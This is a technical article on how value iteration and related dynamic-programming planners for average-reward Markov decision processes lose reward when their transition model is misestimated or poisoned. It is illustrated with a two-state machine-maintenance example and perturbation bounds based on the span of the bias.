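# Robustness of dynamic-programming planners to wrong or altered transition models

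## The planning problem and the average-reward criterion

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with random outcomes. At each step, the system is in one of several states and a decision maker picks an action. The decision maker then receives a reward, and the system moves at random to a new state. Engineers and economists use the model for stock control, maintenance, queues and investment. It is also the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards how to act.

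Dynamic programming is the classical way to solve such a model. A dynamic-programming planner takes a full description of the process and computes a policy, a rule for acting, that no other policy can beat in the process described. If the description contains wrong probabilities, the planner still returns a policy that is optimal for the described process, but that policy may earn quite a different reward in the real system. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), calls the need to know these probabilities precisely a restrictive assumption. A planner is robust to the extent that it loses little reward when this assumption fails, whether through poor estimates, an omission or somebody's interference.

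### States, actions and transition rows

*Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) describes a system whose state s we observe once a day. After each observation we choose an action a from a finite set. We then receive an immediate income r(s, a), and the system moves to a new state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). The table P is the transition model. Its entries for one state and one action form a transition row, a probability distribution over next states. The row depends only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property.

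A small example is enough for most of what follows. A machine is either working or failed. An operator can run a working machine hard or gently, and running it hard produces more output but also more breakdowns. A failed machine earns nothing while a mechanic tries to repair it.

| State | Action | Reward | Probability of working next | Probability of failed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Run hard | 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
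| Working | Run gently | 8 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Failed | Repair | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A policy can depend on the machine's whole history or on the date, or it can choose actions at random. The simplest kind is the stationary deterministic policy, which assigns one fixed action to each state. The machine has just two of these, "always run hard" and "always run gently". A process with S states and A actions in each state has A^S, which is finite but usually far too many to compare one by one. Value iteration, described in the next section, finds the best of them without listing them.

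### Discounted and average reward

To compare policies, we need to reduce each one's endless stream of rewards to a single number. The discounted criterion multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. The average-reward criterion divides the expected total reward over T steps by T and lets T grow without limit. The result is the policy's gain, written g.

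Some problems have an inherent discount factor γ. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give two cases: money now may be worth more than money later, or an outside event may end the process at each step with probability 1 − γ. Where neither applies, the discount factor is an artificial part of the solution method that keeps the sums finite and makes the mathematics easier.

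The average is then the more natural measure. *Hierarchical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan, 2007) lists manufacturing, scheduling, queuing and inventory control as continuing tasks of this sort, and *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to avoid obstacles. Even when money loses value over time, a manager who makes decisions every hour has an hourly discount factor so close to 1 that the average may be the better guide. *Optimal control for production inventory system with various cost criterion* (2022) gives this as a reason for using the average.

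The choice of criterion can change the optimal policy. For the machine, the discounted value of starting in the working state is (1 − γ/2)/(1 − γ) times 10/(1 − 0.3γ) under hard running, or times 8/(1 − 0.45γ) under gentle running. The two values are equal at γ = 20/21, about 0.952. With the same transition model, a planner therefore runs the machine hard at γ = 0.95 and gently at γ = 0.99. Gentle running has the higher gain, as the next calculation will show, so a discount factor of 0.95 gives the wrong policy for anyone who cares about the long run. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the critical discount factor, here 20/21, is hard to determine in general.

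Rewards that come only in an opening phase do not affect the average, since any finite sum divided by T goes to zero as T grows. In a task that ends, with no reward afterward, every policy therefore has gain zero, and the criterion does not distinguish good policies from bad ones.

### Why one fixed action per state is enough

Suppose that the planner knows the true model. Then neither memory nor coin tosses can improve on the best stationary deterministic policy. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, proves this for discounted reward, and the argument is short. Let v(s) be the solution of the Bellman equation

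v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) v(s') ].

If a policy acts for one step from state s and then receives a final reward of v(s') for reaching state s', its expected return is an average of the bracketed quantities for each action, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. This average can't exceed the largest of those quantities, which is v(s). The same bound holds if the policy acts for H steps before receiving the final reward, whose weight γ^H approaches zero as H grows. No policy therefore has an expected return above v(s), and the policy that always takes the maximizing action achieves exactly v(s). Randomizing doesn't help because it only averages over actions, and memory doesn't help because the bracketed quantities don't depend on anything before the current state.

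The result extends to average reward through a limit. Every finite process has a stationary deterministic policy, called "Blackwell optimal", that is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. As γ approaches 1, (1 − γ) times a policy's discounted value tends to its gain, so the Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest gain. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, rely on the same fact for the most general finite processes.

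All of this assumes that the planner knows P. A decision maker who does not know P has good reason to remember the past, because every transition is evidence about the table. Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024), in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore let a learning agent use its whole history, and confine the search for an optimal policy to simple rules only when the model is known. A planner that treats a wrong table as exact has neither the right model nor a way to correct it, because it follows a fixed rule however many unexpected breakdowns occur.

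### Gain, bias and span

Under a fixed policy, the states form a Markov chain, where P and r denote the transition rows and rewards of the actions the policy chooses. The stationary distribution μ gives the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state. It satisfies μ = μP because one more step leaves the shares unchanged. The gain is the average reward weighted by these shares, g = Σ μ(s) r(s).

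In the long run, the machine breaks down as often as it is repaired. Under hard running, 0.2 μ(working) = 0.5 μ(failed), so the machine works 5/7 of the time and earns 10 × 5/7 = 7.143 per step. Under gentle running, 0.05 μ(working) = 0.5 μ(failed), so it works 10/11 of the time and the gain is 8 × 10/11 = 7.273. The gentle policy's margin, meaning its lead in gain over every other deterministic policy, is therefore only 0.130 per step, less than two percent.

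The gain does not reflect where the process starts. The bias, written h, measures the effect of the starting state s. It is the expected sum, over all future steps, of the reward minus the gain. If the chain cycles with a fixed period, this sum may oscillate, and the bias is then the long-run average of the partial sums. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the bias with a plot of expected total reward against the number of steps T. For large T, the total settles around the line gT + h(s), whose slope is the gain g and whose intercept is the bias, so a better starting state raises the line without changing its slope.

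Gain and bias together satisfy the evaluation equation

g + h = r + Ph,

or, written out for a state s, g + h(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s' | s) h(s'). The right-hand side is the reward of this step plus the expected bias of the state that follows. The equation fixes only differences in h, since adding a constant to every entry changes nothing; there is one more unknown than there are equations. The usual remedy is to set h to zero in some reference state.

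For gentle running, setting h(failed) = 0 gives g = 0.5 h(working) for the failed state and g + h(working) = 8 + 0.95 h(working) for the working state. The solution is g = 7.273 and h(working) = 14.545. This value of h(working) is the reward lost during a repair, which takes two steps on average, at the usual 7.273 per step. For hard running, the corresponding bias is 14.286.

The span of the bias, sp(h), is its largest entry minus its smallest. It measures how much the starting state can matter to total reward over a long run, and it does not depend on the choice of reference state. With two states, the span is the difference between their bias values, which is 14.545 for gentle running. That is about 112 times the 0.130 difference in reward per step between the two policies, and this large ratio will matter once the probabilities are wrong.

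### Whether the starting state can matter forever

A policy's gain can depend on the starting state, although so far one number has served for every state. Under a given policy, a recurrent class is a group of states that the process never leaves once inside, and in which it returns to every member again and again. States that it eventually leaves for good are transient. A policy with two recurrent classes can have two different gains, one for each class.

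A process is unichain if every stationary deterministic policy has a single recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. For example, the machine could have an extra state, "new", which it leaves after its first day and never returns to. Whatever the operator does, the machine ends up moving between working and failed, and the first day doesn't affect the gain.

The weakly communicating condition is less strict than the unichain condition. It requires that, apart from states that are transient under every policy, any state can be reached from any other under some policy. Suppose a road runs both ways between two workshops. A worker who always stays put has a gain that depends on the workshop, so the process is not unichain. The best possible gain is still the same from both, because a worker in the poorer workshop can take the road. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and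 Bandit Feedback* (2012) uses a construction of this kind to argue that the unichain condition is too strict. In a less artificial example, *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025) proves that its repair problem, with several components working in parallel, is always weakly communicating, but that for some numbers of components there is a repair policy with two recurrent classes.

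In a multichain process, at least one policy has two or more recurrent classes. The two workshops meet this definition, though many writers call any finite process multichain. Multichain processes cause trouble when they are not even weakly communicating, because a decision can then be irreversible. Yu and Heidt give the example of a robot that descends a steep slope and cannot climb back. Suppose the robot is equally likely to slide into either of two valleys, one with gain 4 and the other with gain 6. Its gain at the top is 5, although each run has a long-run average of either 4 or 6. Evaluation now requires a second equation, g = Pg, where g has an entry for each state and each state's gain equals the expected gain of the next state. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, give both equations and note that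 in such processes even the optimal gain may vary with the starting state.

Every unichain process is weakly communicating, but not every weakly communicating process is unichain. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) observes that much of the theory still assumes the unichain condition. However, checking this condition is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Whether a process belongs to any of these classes depends only on which entries of its transition model are zero, not on the size of the others.

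### How the planner's model can be wrong

Let P now denote the true transition model and P-hat the one the planner uses. The planner picks the policy with the highest gain under P-hat, but that policy's actual long-run average reward is its gain under P.

Sampling error arises when P-hat is estimated from a limited record. Gentle running should produce five breakdowns in a hundred working steps, but three or seven would be no surprise, and the estimate would then be 0.03 or 0.07 instead of 0.05. The error shrinks as the record grows, and statistical methods give a rough estimate of its likely size. In *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the planner has only an estimate of the true model and a radius that limits how far the true model may lie from it.

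More data cannot correct a wrong model structure. Suppose that the chance of a breakdown rises with the time since the last repair. A table with only the states "working" and "failed" cannot represent wear, so every P-hat is wrong. The breakdown probability estimated from a long record is an average over worn and fresh machines, and it depends on how the operator ran them at the time. The case for simple policies also weakens, because a rule that counts the days since the last repair might beat both fixed policies. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, studies planners whose class of models does not contain the true one, and notes that a flawed model may also generate states that never occur in reality and have no true reward. In economics, *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) likewise studies a decision maker who considers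 a family of transition functions that may not include the true one.

Misspecification, which includes sampling error and wrong structure, is unintended, whereas poisoning is deliberate. Rakhsha and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the original process and changes its rewards or transition probabilities as little as possible to make the planner choose a target policy. Chance errors are not targeted, but an attacker can put the whole change into the one row of the transition table that determines the planner's choice. Two tables equally far from the true one can therefore differ greatly in the harm they cause.

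### An altered description and an altered world

It also matters whether the model or the world has been altered. In the ordinary case of a faulty model, the world stays as it was. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* (2023) describes this setting, in which the agent searches for an action in an imperfect model and then takes it in the real world. An attacker who edits the planner's transition table exploits this difference between model and world, whereas one who interferes with the system changes the world itself. Rakhsha and colleagues treat the two attacks separately. Their attacker gives a planner a poisoned process to solve, but when the target is an agent that learns as it goes, the attacker changes the actual rewards and next states at each step.

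The machine example shows why the two call for different remedies. If someone edits the maintenance file so that gentle running appears to fail with probability 0.10, the computed gain of gentle running drops to 6.667. The planner switches to hard running, and the owner loses 0.130 per step until somebody restores the original file. If a saboteur instead damages the bearings so that the machine actually fails with probability 0.10 when run gently, hard running becomes the right choice. A planner that keeps the original file, or has it restored, will then run the machine gently and earn 6.667 per step instead of 7.143.

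The two can also combine. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) includes a setting in which an adversary corrupts the real transitions during data collection, and the resulting policy is tested under the uncorrupted ones. The corruption ends before anyone acts on the data, but it still affects whatever model the planner builds from them.

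## How value iteration turns a transition model into a policy

Value iteration finds the best stationary deterministic policy by comparing actions one state at a time. Given a transition model P-hat, it looks for a number g and a vector h that solve the average-reward optimality equation

g + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P-hat(s' | s, a) h(s') ] for every state s.

This is the evaluation equation with a maximum over actions in place of one policy's fixed action. In a unichain or weakly communicating process, a solution exists, its g is the highest gain, and any policy that takes a maximizing action in every state achieves that gain. With the machine's true probabilities, the solution is the gain and bias of gentle running, 7.273 and 14.545. In the working state, the bracketed expression is 21.818 for gentle running and 21.636 for hard running.

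When the best gain depends on the starting state, two equations are needed. *Bias Optimality for Multichain Markov Decision Processes* (Cao and Zhang, 2005) gives their general form. The first, g(s) = max over a of Σ P-hat(s' | s, a) g(s'), requires each action to lead toward the states with the highest gain. The second is the optimality equation above, with the maximum taken only over actions that satisfy the first.

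### The algorithm

Write TV for the vector that results from putting V in place of h on the right-hand side of the optimality equation. Plain value iteration starts from some V and replaces it with TV again and again. Starting from zero, V(s) after k sweeps is the highest expected total reward that k steps from state s can bring. Relative value iteration adds a subtraction. IISc's *Value Iteration for Average Cost MDPs*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, sets it out for costs. For rewards, the steps are:

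1. Input: the transition rows P-hat, the rewards, a reference state, a tolerance ε and a starting vector h, usually zero.
2. Sweep: for each state, compute r(s, a) + Σ P-hat(s' | s, a) h(s') for every action. Record the largest result and the action that gives it.
3. Subtraction: subtract the reference state's result from every entry. What remains is the new h.
4. Test: compute the span of the difference between the new h and the old one. If it exceeds ε, return to step 2.
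5. Extraction: return the greedy policy, which consists of the actions recorded in the last sweep.

For the machine, the reference state is "failed" and iteration starts from (0, 0). The table lists both plain and relative values.

| Sweep | Plain values (working, failed) | Action when working | Changes (working, failed) | Span of the changes | Relative value of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
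| 1 | (10, 0) | Hard | 10, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | (18, 5) | Hard | 8, 5 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | (25.4, 11.5) | Hard | 7.4, 6.5 | 0.9 | 13.9 |
| 4 | (32.705, 18.45) | Gently | 7.305, 6.95 | 0.355 | 14.255 |
| 5 | (39.992, 25.578) | Gently | 7.287, 7.128 | 0.160 | 14.415 |
| 6 | (47.272, 32.785) | Gently | 7.279, 7.207 | 0.072 | 14.487 |

In the second sweep, hard running gives 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 and gentle running gives 8 + 0.95 × 10 = 17.5. In any sweep, hard running is better by 2 − 0.15d, where d is the gap between the values of the working and failed states, so gentle running is better once d exceeds 13.33. The gap is small at first because a breakdown loses little output when few steps remain. It passes 13.33 in the third sweep, and the recorded action changes to gentle running in the fourth.

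The smallest and largest changes in the fourth sweep, 6.95 and 7.305, are also lower and upper bounds on the best gain. Let δ be the vector of changes in one sweep from V, and let π be the policy that the sweep records. Under π, the rewards plus P-hat times V equal V + δ. Averaging both sides with π's stationary distribution μ cancels the terms in V, because μP-hat = μ. The gain of π is therefore Σ μ(s) δ(s), a weighted average of the changes, so it is at least the smallest change. In the fourth sweep, it is 10/11 × 7.305 + 1/11 × 6.95 = 7.273. For any other policy, the rewards plus P-hat times V are at most V + δ, because the sweep took the maximum, so that policy's gain cannot exceed the largest change.

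The recorded policy's gain therefore falls short of the best possible gain by at most the span of the changes, which is the reason for the stopping test. After the sixth sweep, this shortfall is at most 0.072. Gentle running has a gain 0.130 higher than the next-best policy, so the recorded policy must by then be the optimal one.

### Growing values and periodic chains

The plain values rise by roughly the gain in every sweep, because each sweep adds one more step of reward. After a million sweeps, the machine's values would be near 7.27 million. Single-precision numbers of that size are spaced 0.5 apart, which is too coarse to distinguish two actions whose brackets differ by 0.18. Subtracting a reference value keeps the numbers small without changing any decision, because it shifts every action's bracket by the same amount.

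Dividing the plain values by the number of sweeps also gives bounded numbers. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs*, recall that these averages always approach the best gain, with an error proportional to 1/k after k sweeps. But they are poor estimates early on. After four sweeps they are 8.18 and 4.61. Della Vecchia, Di Marco and Jean-Marie (2011), in *Illustrated review of convergence conditions of the value iteration algorithm*, point out that the averages also don't ensure a good policy.

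In a discounted problem, each sweep is a contraction. It multiplies the largest difference between any two value vectors by at most γ, so repeated sweeps converge to the same solution from any starting values. Without discounting, adding 100 to every entry of V adds 100 to every entry of TV, so the original and shifted vectors stay 100 apart after every sweep. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) notes that the average-reward update is therefore not a contraction in any norm. For the same reason, solutions of the optimality equation are never unique, as *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) points out for the learning version of the algorithm.

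Adding a constant to every entry of a vector leaves its span unchanged, so the span can shrink where a norm cannot. Multiplying a vector by a transition matrix replaces each entry with a weighted average of entries, which never increases the span. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) explains that, for a fixed policy, the worst-case shrinkage factor in one sweep is the Dobrushin coefficient. This coefficient is half the sum of absolute differences between the policy's two most different transition rows. The gentle policy's rows are (0.95, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.5), so its coefficient is 0.45. The spans in the last three lines of the table fall by that factor.

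If two rows have no next state in common, the coefficient is 1 and a single sweep may not shrink the span. This may be harmless if later sweeps mix the values, but in a periodic chain they never do. IISc gives a two-state chain that always moves to the other state, with one-step costs of 1 and 2. Starting from (0, 0), successive sweeps give the values (1, 2), (3, 3), (4, 5), (6, 6) and so on. The changes alternate between (1, 2) and (2, 1), so their span remains 1 and the stopping test is never met.

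The two-state chain has only one policy, so the oscillation doesn't affect the choice of actions. In the 2012 journal version of their review, Della Vecchia and colleagues describe a five-state process where the oscillation makes the greedy policy alternate forever between an optimal policy and one whose gain from three of the states is 3 instead of 4.

The usual remedy is the aperiodicity transformation, which Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant credit to Schweitzer in *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. It replaces P-hat with a mixture in which the process stays put with some probability, say one half, and otherwise moves as before. Every policy keeps its stationary distribution, since μP-hat = μ implies that μ is also stationary for the mixture. If the rewards are unchanged, every policy also keeps its gain. In IISc's example, the first two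 sweeps now give values of (1, 2) and (2.5, 3.5), so both values change by 1.5 in the second sweep, which is the exact average cost. The machine example doesn't need the transformation because the machine can remain in either state.

### How many sweeps are enough

In an older paper, *Geometric convergence of value-iteration in multichain Markov renewal programming*, Schweitzer and Federgruen proved that whenever value iteration converges, as it does for aperiodic processes, it eventually does so at a geometric rate, whatever the chain structure. Because the rate may set in late, this result does not bound the error after a fixed number of sweeps, such as a hundred.

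Lee and Ryu prove bounds for a finite number of sweeps. In their anchored value iteration, each new vector is a mixture of TV and the starting vector, with weight 2/(k + 2) on the starting vector in sweep k. The idea comes from Halpern, who published it in 1967 for updates that are not contractions. In a weakly communicating process, periodic or not, the greedy policy's loss after k sweeps is at most 8/(k + 1) times the largest entrywise distance between the starting vector and a solution h. Lee and Ryu also construct, for each k, a unichain process with at least k + 2 states in which no method that linearly combines the results of its sweeps can reduce the largest error in the optimality equation below 1/(k + 1) times that distance. They conclude that rates like 1/k are right for average reward.

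Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, call this impression incomplete and potentially misleading. They prove that if the optimal policy is unique, unichain and aperiodic, the span of the error in plain value iteration shrinks by a fixed factor over every n² sweeps, where n is the number of states. This does not contradict Lee and Ryu's lower bound, which concerns the largest error, not the span, and covers runs with fewer sweeps than states. In such runs, a reward at one end of a long chain cannot yet affect the value at the other end, because its influence moves one transition per sweep. Mustafin and colleagues' analysis fits a planner that sweeps until the span is small, although their factor may be very close to 1.

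For the machine, when both versions start from zero, plain value iteration picks gentle running in the fourth sweep and the anchored version picks it only in the 42nd. Lee and Ryu's bound doesn't guarantee the right policy until about 450 sweeps. Anchoring is useful mainly for processes where plain sweeps stall.

Multichain processes are harder because the policy must also steer toward the best region. Lee and Ryu's guarantee for them begins only after a number of sweeps that grows with 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest drop in attainable gain that a single wrong action can cause. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) removes this delay with a two-phase method. The first phase runs n plain sweeps and divides the total change in each state's value by n to estimate the gain from that state. By the end of this phase, states that lead to better regions have visibly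 larger values, which helps the policy steer toward those regions. The second phase starts from these values and runs n anchored sweeps, subtracting the estimated gains each time.

The loss of the resulting policy is at most of order (D + 1)/n times the initial distance from a solution, where D is the longest expected time that any policy can spend on actions that lower the attainable gain. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a robot on a summit chooses between two valleys whose gains differ by 0.01. Then 1/Δ is 100, but D is only 1, because the robot can choose the worse valley only once. Zurek and Chen also show that the error in the optimality equation shrinks as fast as in weakly communicating processes, up to a constant factor, which disproves a conjecture of Lee and Ryu.

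### Policy iteration and linear programming

Policy iteration evaluates a policy, uses that policy's bias to pick the best action in each state, and repeats until no action changes. Starting from hard running, whose bias in the working state is 14.286, the brackets are 21.571 for gentle and 21.429 for hard, so the first round switches to gentle running and the second confirms it. Multiplying the improvement of 0.143 by 10/11, the fraction of time the machine is working under gentle running, gives the margin of 0.130 between the two policies' gains. Cao and Zhang derive the whole method from this formula for the difference between two gains. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, construct processes with at most four actions per state on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. A variant that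 changes only the most profitable action in each round needs a polynomial number of rounds on every deterministic process.

Linear programming solves for x(s, a), the long-run share of time that the process spends in each state and action. In a unichain process, it maximizes Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) over nonnegative shares that add up to 1, provided that the flow into each state under P-hat equals the flow out. In the solution for the machine, the shares are 10/11 for working gently and 1/11 for repair. If only one policy is optimal under P-hat, exact versions of all three methods find it, so switching methods doesn't protect against a wrong P-hat.

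### Where a wrong row enters

The transition model affects a sweep only through the sum Σ P-hat(s' | s, a) V(s'). Each sweep multiplies a wrong row by the current value vector, so the error enters the new values, and the next sweep multiplies every row by those values. Suppose the maintenance file lists the failure probability of hard running as 0.18 instead of 0.2. The first sweep still gives (10, 0), the second gives (18.2, 5) and the fourth gives (33.264, 18.712), and the recorded action is "hard" in every sweep.

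The algorithm converges as usual. The span of the changes in the fourth sweep is 0.328, slightly smaller than the 0.355 under the correct table. The changes in the fifth sweep bound the gain between 7.276 and 7.381. These bounds are correct for the supplied model, in which hard running earns 7.353. On the real machine, hard running earns 7.143 and the best policy earns 7.273, both below the lower bound.

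The stopping rule thus guarantees a near-optimal policy only for the model supplied. In MDP Toolbox for MATLAB, for example, *mdp_relative_value_iteration* takes P and the rewards as inputs and stops when it finds an "epsilon-optimal" policy or reaches an iteration limit. Epsilon measures computational error, the loss from stopping early or calculating inexactly, which can be reduced with a smaller epsilon or more precise arithmetic. Murthy and colleagues bound this kind of error for approximate policy iteration. If each improvement step is off by at most ε and each evaluation by at most δ, the eventual loss is at most ((1 + c)ε + 2δ)/c, where c is a lower bound on the share of time that any policy spends in any state. The bound goes to zero as ε and δ do, but it applies only to the loss under the transition probabilities used in those steps.

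Model error remains after a perfect calculation. Write g(π, P) for the gain of policy π under model P and g*(P) for the best gain under P. The real loss of the computed policy π then splits into three parts:

g*(P) − g(π, P) = [g*(P) − g*(P-hat)] + [g*(P-hat) − g(π, P-hat)] + [g(π, P-hat) − g(π, P)].

The middle bracket is the computational error, which the stopping rule controls. The outer two are differences between the models. In the example, the outer brackets are −0.080 and 0.210, and the middle one is zero after enough sweeps. The whole loss of 0.130 therefore comes from the wrong row.

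### Why the policy jumps

Let q be the failure probability that the planner's table gives for hard running, with everything else correct. The computed gain is 5/(q + 0.5) for hard running and 7.273 for gentle running, so the two are equal at q = 0.1875. As q falls below this value, the best computed gain changes continuously, but the maximizing action switches abruptly from "gently" to "hard". The true probability is 0.2, so underestimating it by just over 0.0125 is enough to change the planner's choice.

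The real gain is 7.273 for every q above 0.1875 and 7.143 for every q below it. An estimate of 0.4 still produces the right policy even though it is twice the true value, while an estimate of 0.18 is much closer but produces the wrong one. At 0.1875 the two actions tie, and the result depends on the program's tie-breaking rule.

The planner also switches to hard running if its failure probability for gentle running rises above 0.06 (the true value is 0.05) or if its repair probability rises above 0.55 (the true value is 0.5). The failed state offers no choice of action, but its row in the transition model determines the expected repair time and therefore how much output is lost in a breakdown.

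## What a small error in the transition probabilities costs

Testing one probability at a time works for a machine with three transition rows, but not for a process with thousands. A general method needs a formula that calculates the difference in gain from the difference between two transition models.

### One policy under two models

Fix a policy, and let both models have the same rewards. Under P, the policy's gain g and bias h satisfy the evaluation equation g + h = r + Ph. Under P-hat, its gain is g-hat and its stationary distribution is μ-hat. Averaging the evaluation equation over the states with weights μ-hat gives

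g + μ-hat h = μ-hat r + μ-hat P h.

The term μ-hat r is g-hat. The term μ-hat h equals μ-hat P-hat h, because μ-hat is stationary under P-hat. Rearranging gives the gain-difference identity:

g-hat − g = μ-hat (P-hat − P) h.

The identity is exact for errors of any size. For each state, (P-hat − P)h is the amount by which the wrong row overstates the expected bias of the next state, and μ-hat weights this amount by the time spent in the state. An error therefore has little effect if the process rarely visits the state, or if the error only moves probability between next states of similar bias.

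Suppose the maintenance file lists the failure probability of hard running as 0.15 instead of 0.2. This error moves 0.05 of probability from "failed" to "working", whose bias is 14.286 higher, so it overstates the expected bias by 0.05 × 14.286 = 0.714. Under P-hat, the machine works 10/13 of the time, so the predicted gain of 7.692 exceeds the real gain of 7.143 by 0.714 × 10/13 = 0.549.

Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott (2016), in *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains*, give the corresponding formula for stationary distributions, which they call the update formula. They trace the study of such changes to a 1968 paper by Schweitzer.

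Often we know only how large the error can be, not where it lies. The usual measure for a row is the l1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between its entries in the two models. For the machine's wrong row it is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. Let ε be the largest such row error. Each row of P-hat − P adds up to zero, so subtracting a constant from h leaves (P-hat − P)h unchanged. If we subtract the midpoint between the largest and smallest entries of h, no entry is further from zero than sp(h)/2. Each entry of (P-hat − P)h is then at most ε sp(h)/2 in absolute value, and so is their average:

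|g-hat − g| ≤ ½ ε sp(h).

For the machine, the bound is 0.05 × 14.286 = 0.714, 30 percent above the actual difference of 0.549. The bound is higher because it is calculated as if the machine used the wrong row at every step.

In *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes*, Ortner (2024) proves this bound for any policy that is unichain under P, with no condition on P-hat. If the process has several recurrent classes under P-hat, μ-hat is the long-run share of time spent in each state from a given starting state. The bound also holds with the two models swapped if the policy's gain is constant under P-hat. The swapped version is useful in practice because the planner can compute the bias under P-hat but not under the unknown P.

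Any valid version of the bound must depend on the span. Ortner (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation, Approximation, and Aggregation for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, shows this with a pair of slow two-state chains. For example, suppose a chain leaves state 1 with probability 0.0015 and state 2 with probability 0.001, and only state 2 gives a reward of 1 per step. The gain is 0.6. If the probability of leaving state 1 drops by 0.0005, to 0.001, the gain falls by a sixth, to 0.5. The span of the bias in the original chain is 400, so the bound allows a difference in gain of up to 0.2.

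### From one policy to the planner's loss

The planner compares many policies, and the wrong model distorts all their gains. Let π* be the best policy under P and π-hat the best under P-hat. The loss is the gain that π* would earn in the real process minus the gain that π-hat does earn there. Adding and subtracting each policy's gain under P-hat gives

g(π*, P) − g(π-hat, P) = [g(π*, P) − g(π*, P-hat)] + [g(π*, P-hat) − g(π-hat, P-hat)] + [g(π-hat, P-hat) − g(π-hat, P)].

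The middle bracket is never positive, because π-hat is the best policy under P-hat. Each outer bracket compares one policy with itself under the two models, so the previous bound applies to it. Writing h* for the bias of π* and h' for the bias of π-hat, we get

loss ≤ ½ ε [sp(h*) + sp(h')].

This requires each policy to have constant gain, meaning the same gain from every starting state, in the model from which we take its bias. An optimal policy has constant gain in its own model if that model is weakly communicating, so we can take h* from P and h' from P-hat when both models are weakly communicating. Taking both from P requires a further assumption, because π-hat may have two recurrent classes with different gains in the real process even if it has constant gain in the planner's model.

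Ortner's 2025 chapter assumes that both policies have constant gains in both models and bounds the loss using the diameter D, the largest expected travel time between any two states when each trip uses its fastest policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the biases of any two states in a solution of the optimality equation differ by at most D, because a process in the worse state could travel to the better one and lose at most 1 per step on the way. If neither model has a diameter above D, the loss is therefore at most εD.

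### A wrong prediction and a wrong choice

If the model lists the failure probability of hard running as 0.15, the planner chooses hard running and loses the margin of 0.130. The bound on the loss is 0.05 × (14.545 + 14.286) = 1.442, about eleven times the actual loss.

The excess comes from all three brackets. The table's rows for gentle running are correct, so the first bracket is zero, but the bound allows 0.727 for it. The middle bracket is −0.420, which the bound leaves out. The last bracket is 0.549, and the bound allows 0.714 for it.

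The error in the predicted gain is a poor guide to the loss, as other wrong entries in the maintenance file show:

| Wrong entry | True value | Policy chosen | Predicted gain | Real gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard running fails: 0.15 | 0.20 | Hard | 7.692 | 7.143 | 0.130 |
| Hard running fails: 0.05 | 0.20 | Hard | 9.091 | 7.143 | 0.130 |
| Gentle running fails: 0.02 | 0.05 | Gentle | 7.692 | 7.273 | 0 |
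| Repair succeeds: 0.40 | 0.50 | Gentle | 7.111 | 7.273 | 0 |

The first and third files lead to the same prediction, but only the first leads to a loss. The second file's prediction is much further off than the first's, but the loss is the same. The wrong repair probability lowers the computed gains of both policies without changing their order. The prediction error matters to an owner who budgets for the predicted output, but the choice of policy depends only on which policy has the higher computed gain.

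The loss bound is much tighter when we use it to find how large an error must be before the planner can choose wrongly. Any wrong choice reduces the gain by at least the margin of 0.130. If each of the three probabilities is off by at most δ, half the row error is at most δ and the loss is at most 28.83δ. This is less than the margin when δ is below 0.0045, so the planner must then choose gentle running. The exact threshold is 0.005, at which both policies can have the same computed gain of 7.214. This happens when the failure probabilities are 0.195 for hard running and 0.055 for gentle running, and the repair probability is 0.505. The bound is therefore close to the truth for the most harmful combination of small errors, but it greatly overstates the harm from the single wrong entry of 0.15.

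### Condition numbers

The span of the bias depends on the rewards. Much of the work on Markov chains leaves rewards out and asks how far the stationary distribution can move when the transition rows change. The typical bound has the form

distance between μ and μ-hat ≤ κ ε,

where κ, the condition number, depends only on the original chain. Such a bound also limits the change in gain for any rewards, since the gain is the average reward under the stationary distribution.

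Some condition numbers use the mean first passage time τ(i, j), the expected number of steps the chain takes to reach state j from state i. Under hard running, the machine takes 5 steps on average to fail and 2 to recover. Cho and Meyer proved that μ(j), the long-run share of time in state j, changes by at most ½ μ(j) ε times the longest mean first passage time to j. For the working state, the bound is ½ × 5/7 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.071, and the actual change is 0.055.

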